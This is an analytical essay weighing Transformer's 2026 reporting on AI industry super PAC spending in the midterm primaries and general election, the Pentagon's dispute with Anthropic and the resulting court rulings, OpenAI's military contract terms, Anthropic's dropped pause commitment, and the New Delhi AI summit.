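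They also showed the industry campaign's close ties to one firm, Targeted Victory. Tad Rupp, who runs American Resolve, is a partner there. American Resolve's secretary, Jill Barclay, is a former managing director of the firm and now president of Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm. Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, was a vice president at the firm when American Resolve began.

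Transformer raised two possible conflicts of interest. In 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Meta had hired Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok, and early in 2023 Leamer's Digital First Project ran ads attacking TikTok. The timing suggests a link, but the filings don't include a donor list, so they cannot show that Meta paid for the ads. American Resolve also gave $20,000 to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, whose board included Leamer and whose officers included American Resolve's founder, Stephen DeMaura.

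Leamer referred questions about the grant to the two organisations. The Alliance said it did not comment on grants, and DeMaura, Rupp and Targeted Victory did not respond. Leamer also criticised Transformer's funding.

### What the March primaries measured

Texas and North Carolina held the first big primaries on 3 March. In Texas a candidate needs more than half the vote to avoid a run-off. Irwin compared the two networks' results three days later:

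| Candidate | Backed by | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R, Texas) | Leading the Future | $747,550 | Won outright |
| Jessica Steinmann (R, Texas) | Leading the Future | $511,025 | Won outright |
| Laurie Buckhout (R, North Carolina) | Leading the Future | $509,067 | Won by five points |
| Valerie Foushee (D, North Carolina) | Public First | $1.62m | Won narrowly |

Public First's three Texas candidates, the Republicans Alexandra Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred, all went to run-offs. On election night Leading the Future could claim three wins out of three for about $1.77m, while Public First had one win out of four. Irwin argued that Leading the Future was "claiming sure-fire winners as its own" and that Public First was spending where its money might change the result.

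Her distinction matters because a PAC's influence is the change it makes to a candidate's chances. Suppose a PAC backs three candidates and raises each one's chance of winning from 95 to 98 per cent. All three will probably win, but the PAC's money has added only 0.09 of a seat on average. A PAC that raises one candidate's chance from 50 to 60 per cent adds slightly more, 0.10 of a seat, even though that candidate will still lose four times in ten.

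Irwin's evidence that the races were safe is weaker than she suggested. She wrote that outright wins showed they "were never close", but the margins include any effect the ads had. Transformer's earlier article, *The AI midterm races to watch*, is better evidence. In January, it called Gober's race a "layup" for the industry because the retiring congressman had endorsed him. Foushee's narrow win, similarly, does not show that $1.62m made the difference.

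Leading the Future also entered difficult contests. At about the same time, its spending against Bores reached $1.95m, more than it had spent on the three winners combined. Within a week of Irwin's analysis, it had spent another $578,986 supporting Tom Sell, a Texas Republican in a run-off. Its tracked spending also included Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost in Illinois. Irwin had predicted that the contrast would become less clear.

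Safe races can still be worth the money to a PAC. Irwin thought that a PAC could use easy wins to gain loyalty and to warn other candidates, especially those without a firm position on AI. Fairshake backed candidates in safe races on a larger scale. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted 74 wins out of 74 where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but 10 out of 18 in competitive races. A Fairshake spokesman had advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent, but the group had spent about half of its $154.5m backing candidates who lost.

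A candidate's win is also weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because the ads are often about other subjects. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised Gober as a "MAGA warrior", while a Think Big ad promoted a Utah Democrat as someone who "fought back against MAGA".

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

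Leading the Future made Bores its first target because of the RAISE Act. In January, Hashim put Bores's Manhattan primary first in a list of seven races and warned that the attack could backfire by helping Bores stand out. The list also gave betting odds of 47 per cent for Micah Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman, and 31 per cent for Bores. A reader commented that people had bet less than $6,000 on the race in two months, which made the odds weak evidence.

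By March each network had a poll that supported its account of the race. Public First's had Bores at 20 per cent, one point ahead of Lasher. Leading the Future's had him at 11 per cent, well behind Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, at 23 per cent. Transformer published both and concluded that the effect of the ads was "still very unclear". It also cited a poll for another candidate, George Conway, that put Bores at 11 per cent. That supported Leading the Future's figure, though Conway had a reason to publicise a weak result for a rival.

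Bores's account of leaving Palantir also became an issue. He said he quit over its contracts with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Irwin relayed a Bloomberg report that Bores had cited burnout and travel when he left, shortly after receiving a warning over alleged sexual comments to a colleague. Bores disputes the allegation. Politico found that he kept Palantir stock until three months into his campaign. He made between $1,000 and $2,500 on the sale, and the proceeds went to immigrant rights groups.

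Irwin added that a former colleague recalled no obvious "bad blood". She allowed that Bores might have had several reasons for leaving, and this evidence doesn't establish more than that. Leading the Future was attacking Bores over Palantir even though Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was a donor to its network. In April, Transformer also reported a watchdog's concern that DREAM NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores, might be coordinating illegally with his campaign.

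Lasher won on 23 June by 39 per cent to Bores's 35, with 85 per cent of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Leading the Future's March poll had put him at 6 per cent. The network had spent more than $8.1m opposing Bores, and Public First had spent about $15m supporting him.

Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Lasher, was not an opponent of regulation. Stan (2026) noted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The result doesn't settle Hashim's question about a backlash. The attacks made Bores nationally known and brought in money to defend him, but they may also have cost him votes, and we can't know how he would have done without them.

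### November

AI super PACs spent $79m on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle. Most of it went to primaries, and Sledge counted $21.3m spent on Bores alone. Sledge found only 5 per cent of the PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had $34m available then.

Its affiliate American Mission and another group, Building the Future, spent $4.8m supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. This was the industry's largest outlay on a competitive general election. Graham lost by 51.1 to 46.7 per cent to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Buckhout, who had won easily in March, conceded to the Democratic incumbent. The networks took opposite sides in Florida's 25th district, where the Republican backed by Public First lost despite $857,426 in support.

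Republicans did badly that night, and most of those backed by either network in close races lost, so Public First overstated its case when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. That count combined the two industries, and crypto groups had spent $64m on Ohio's Senate race alone.

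The results support Hashim's January view that industry backing could be a liability where voters disliked data centres. He had suggested that Haley Stevens, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, might be unwise to seek such money. In November, voters across the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20m unspent.

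## Interviews and public statements: the Pentagon dispute and the India summit

Transformer could not check most of its reporting on the Pentagon dispute or the New Delhi summit against a public record. Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated in private, and Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* noted that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's military contract was fully public. Transformer interviewed one of the summit's organisers while they were still bargaining with companies. The coverage therefore depended on what participants chose to say, which is good evidence of their positions but weaker evidence of what happened in the negotiations. A lawsuit later made public some of the private emails from the Pentagon dispute.

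### The ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Their terms were looser than an ordinary customer's. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", which meant that only the law, not the supplier, would limit how the military used a model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the new term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Press reports citing unnamed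 people made the disagreement public that month.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a problem that a better model could fix. Its objection on surveillance was that AI allows things existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not resolve it.

The Pentagon maintained that a supplier may not restrict lawful military use. *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in either of the disputed ways. The Pentagon was concerned about who would decide. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If his account is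 right, an operation might have to wait for a phone call. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argued more generally that the military cannot plan around a vital supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

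Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5pm on 27 February to agree. If he didn't, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal.

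The formal designation is dated 3 March and reached Anthropic on 4 March. A Pentagon memorandum of 5 March gave the department's offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Surveillance at any company

Hashim published his first argument, *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic*, in Transformer on the day Hegseth and Amodei met. He considered Anthropic's refusal less important than what its competitors might accept. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses, and Michael claimed that OpenAI and Google had agreed in principle. Hashim feared that AI could do the work of a huge number of investigators, searching Americans' personal data for people the government disliked. He quoted Amodei's warning that a government might generate a list of everyone who disagreed with it, and noted that the Department of Homeland Security had recently demanded information on users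 who criticised immigration agents. He argued that because other checks were failing, companies had to defend civil liberties themselves.

Hegseth's January order covered all suppliers, which supports Hashim's claim that the dispute was not only about Anthropic. Michael's claim about OpenAI and Google was less well supported. Hashim also cited reports that Google was "close" to a deal and OpenAI "not close", and an official in the middle of a negotiation has reasons to make agreement sound near.

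Hashim's remedy is harder to defend than his diagnosis. One company's refusal protects nobody if the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. Hashim saw this, so he appealed to Google and OpenAI. But a boycott by every capable developer would be hard to achieve when xAI has already signed. It would also leave a few executives deciding what an elected government may do within the law, whereas Congress could restrict the surveillance directly.

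### What OpenAI signed

Altman had told OpenAI's staff before the deadline that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI's statement on its deal, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract nevertheless allowed "all lawful purposes".

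Hashim's second argument was that the limit on surveillance was not binding. In Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, he began with why Anthropic's talks had failed. The *New York Times* had reported that Michael wanted Anthropic to allow the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Anthropic would let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law, but wanted a binding promise about the commercial data. Michael then attacked Amodei on social media for trying to keep the department from using "any *PUBLIC* database". The two sides described the data differently but agreed that the dispute was about it, which makes this one of the better-supported facts about the closed talks.

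OpenAI's original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning a list of existing laws and directives. Hashim found three loopholes. The government might not consider purchased data private. Almost any restriction would mean the monitoring was no longer "unconstrained". And agencies already relied on the listed authorities. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant.

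He also raised the problem with OpenAI. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, had claimed that the Pentagon had no legal authority for such work. She later conceded that OpenAI could not "protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets", but maintained that the contract banned mass domestic surveillance. When Hashim asked where, she did not answer. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, could not point to a clause when someone asked him a similar question.

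On 2 March OpenAI published amended terms that prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, explicitly including surveillance through commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The amendment closes much of the gap Hashim had found, but his article did not mention it, although it quoted reporting from the same day. The added language suggests he had read the first version correctly. The new terms still leave some room for surveillance of Americans, because they cover only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. An analyst who searched a purchased dataset for a foreign suspect and collected records on thousands of Americans in the process might not violate them.

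The amendment left the weapons clause unchanged. That clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI answered that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. The published extract dates only one rule, a 2023 directive on testing autonomous systems.

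OpenAI's better defence is that it has safeguards beyond the contract's wording. Its models run only in the cloud, behind filters that it controls, and its own security-cleared staff work alongside the military. It claimed that the agreement therefore had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic’s". The claim has some support on enforcement, because Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. But Anthropic's terms were clearer, since they excluded two uses whether or not the law allowed them. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert whom Hashim quoted, pointed out that if OpenAI's filters block a lawful use, the public cannot tell which part of the contract prevails.

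### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation and the federal ban later that month, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

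The government relied essentially on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. In her order, Lin also quoted an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation: "I think we are very close here." According to the *Times* account that Hashim relied on, Hegseth declared the talks over on 27 February. They in fact continued, but the public statements did not reveal this.

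The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other statute, reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

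Evidence that Anthropic cannot change a deployed model does not settle Katsas's worry about design, because the company still trains the next one. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from its competitors in that the government distrusted it. The appeals court thought a defence secretary could reasonably act on that distrust, while Lin thought it was mostly a reaction to criticism. The Pentagon's technical argument is harder to sustain because it accepted a deal with OpenAI, which can update the filters on a running system.

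The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and contract work, but Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all ties. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to the rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

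A final win for Anthropic would not settle Hashim's question about surveillance, because Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, including one that sets no limits.

### The promise to pause

In the week of the ultimatum, Anthropic also rewrote its responsible scaling policy, the company's rules tying the development and release of its models to safety measures. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Hashim led that Friday's edition of Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, with commentary on the change, and interviewed Jared Kaplan, the co-founder responsible for the policy.

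Kaplan said that Anthropic had made its original commitments alone in the hope that a treaty or legislation would follow, but neither had. He argued that if the company stopped training advanced models while others continued, it would lose its credibility on AI risk and its ability to study the most capable systems. Holden Karnofsky, one of the originators of the idea, gave a different reason in a post that Hashim summarised. He said the old promises had created pressure to understate what models could do in internal risk assessments, because a high assessment could trigger obligations the company could not meet. Anthropic did promise to keep its original commitments if it had a substantial lead over its rivals.

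Hashim accepted that the reasoning worked "on its own terms", since Anthropic adds little danger by releasing a dangerous model if OpenAI will release one anyway. He objected that the policy repeatedly described what Anthropic "cannot" do alone when "will not" was more accurate, and concluded that voluntary commitments don't work. The reasoning is also weak because every leading developer can use it to justify continuing, and each one that continues gives the others an excuse to do the same.

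Karnofsky's point is also a problem for binding law, the solution Hashim prefers. A statute that imposed duties whenever a company judged its own model dangerous would create the same pressure to judge it safe. To avoid this, the law would need to require outside assessors with access to the models, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does.

In the same commentary, Hashim called Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon "principled — and admirable" but accused the company of "gutting" a principle that had set it apart. These judgements are consistent because he assessed both decisions by whether the company made sacrifices for safety. He had criticised Amodei's policy proposals only four weeks earlier. The interview establishes Anthropic's stated reasons, but Kaplan was unlikely to tell a reporter whether competition or the prospect of lost revenue weighed more heavily inside the company.

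### Forecasting New Delhi

The international AI summits also produced mainly voluntary promises. The series began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the United States, China and others acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI. In Seoul in 2024, developers committed to safety testing. The 2025 summit in Paris largely set safety aside. The week before the fourth summit opened in New Delhi in February 2026, Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* predicted that delegates would not "get much done".

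For this coverage, Transformer relied mostly on people speaking on the record. Abhishek Singh, who runs the Indian government's AI Mission and was one of the summit's lead organisers, described three goals: for countries to discuss how AI could empower people and promote innovation, for India to present itself as a provider of AI services to the world, and for poorer countries to get better access to computing power, data and algorithms. Seven working groups, which the organisers called "chakras", covered subjects from jobs to economic development. The safety group, led by Brazil and Japan, was to produce a global governance framework and a shared collection of tools for testing AI, called the "trusted AI commons". Few details of the framework existed.

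Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, a group that organises talks on AI governance, worried that seven themes would dilute what Bletchley had started. Singh rejected the criticism and called the agenda "wide and comprehensive". He said safety was still on the agenda, but the conversation had moved on, and in two years "the worst has not come true". That is weak reassurance about risks people expect from systems more capable than those of the past two years. His case for a broad agenda is stronger. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream discussions of AI safety had not included enough expertise from developing countries. She and her partners planned to launch a research network at the summit to change this.

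Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School doubted that one meeting could serve both purposes. An AI superpower has little incentive to discuss national security with countries that do not build advanced models, and most developing countries care more about access than about catastrophe. She and her co-authors had proposed two tracks. A core group of leading countries and companies would deal with the safety of advanced AI, and a larger forum would discuss how the technology could serve the public. In Transformer's view, Bletchley and Seoul had resembled the first track, and Paris and New Delhi were drifting towards the second, where the United Nations was already working.

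### What the summit produced

The New Delhi Declaration largely matched the forecast. More than 80 countries endorsed it, including the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris text a year earlier, and China. The declaration followed the seven themes and included the trusted AI commons, but it was entirely voluntary and placed no obligations on the developers of advanced models. Velasco's argument implies that a text so many governments with different interests can sign is unlikely to require much of any of them.

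The companies did more than Transformer had expected. Singh had wanted them to share data on how people use AI so that governments could plan retraining, and had called this a "work in progress". At the summit, leading developers agreed to a version of this when they signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, promising to provide anonymised, aggregated findings about real-world use to inform policy on jobs and skills. They also promised to test their models better in different languages and cultural settings.

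The effect of the usage pledge depends on the company. Anthropic, which Singh had held up as the model, already published this kind of data, so signing required little change. New disclosures by developers that had published nothing similar would be better evidence that the summit mattered. Transformer had also argued that even successful data-sharing would be inadequate, because retraining would be "a drop in the bucket" if AI advanced as fast as many people expected. The companies' agreement does not answer that objection to the goal itself.

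The commitments count against part of Transformer's explanation, which credited the concrete results at Bletchley and Seoul to the small number of countries present. The Seoul testing commitments came from companies, and companies also made commitments in New Delhi, where far more governments were present. The results differed because Britain and South Korea had made safety the purpose of their summits, while India's organiser was asking for usage data.

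Transformer judged the summit by progress on governing advanced AI, and most of the people it quoted worked in that field. An Indian official who wanted investment and customers for the country's AI industry could reasonably judge the summit a success. One governance expert, whom Transformer did not name, set the lowest standard, which was that the summit series should survive so that governments have somewhere to meet if something goes badly wrong.
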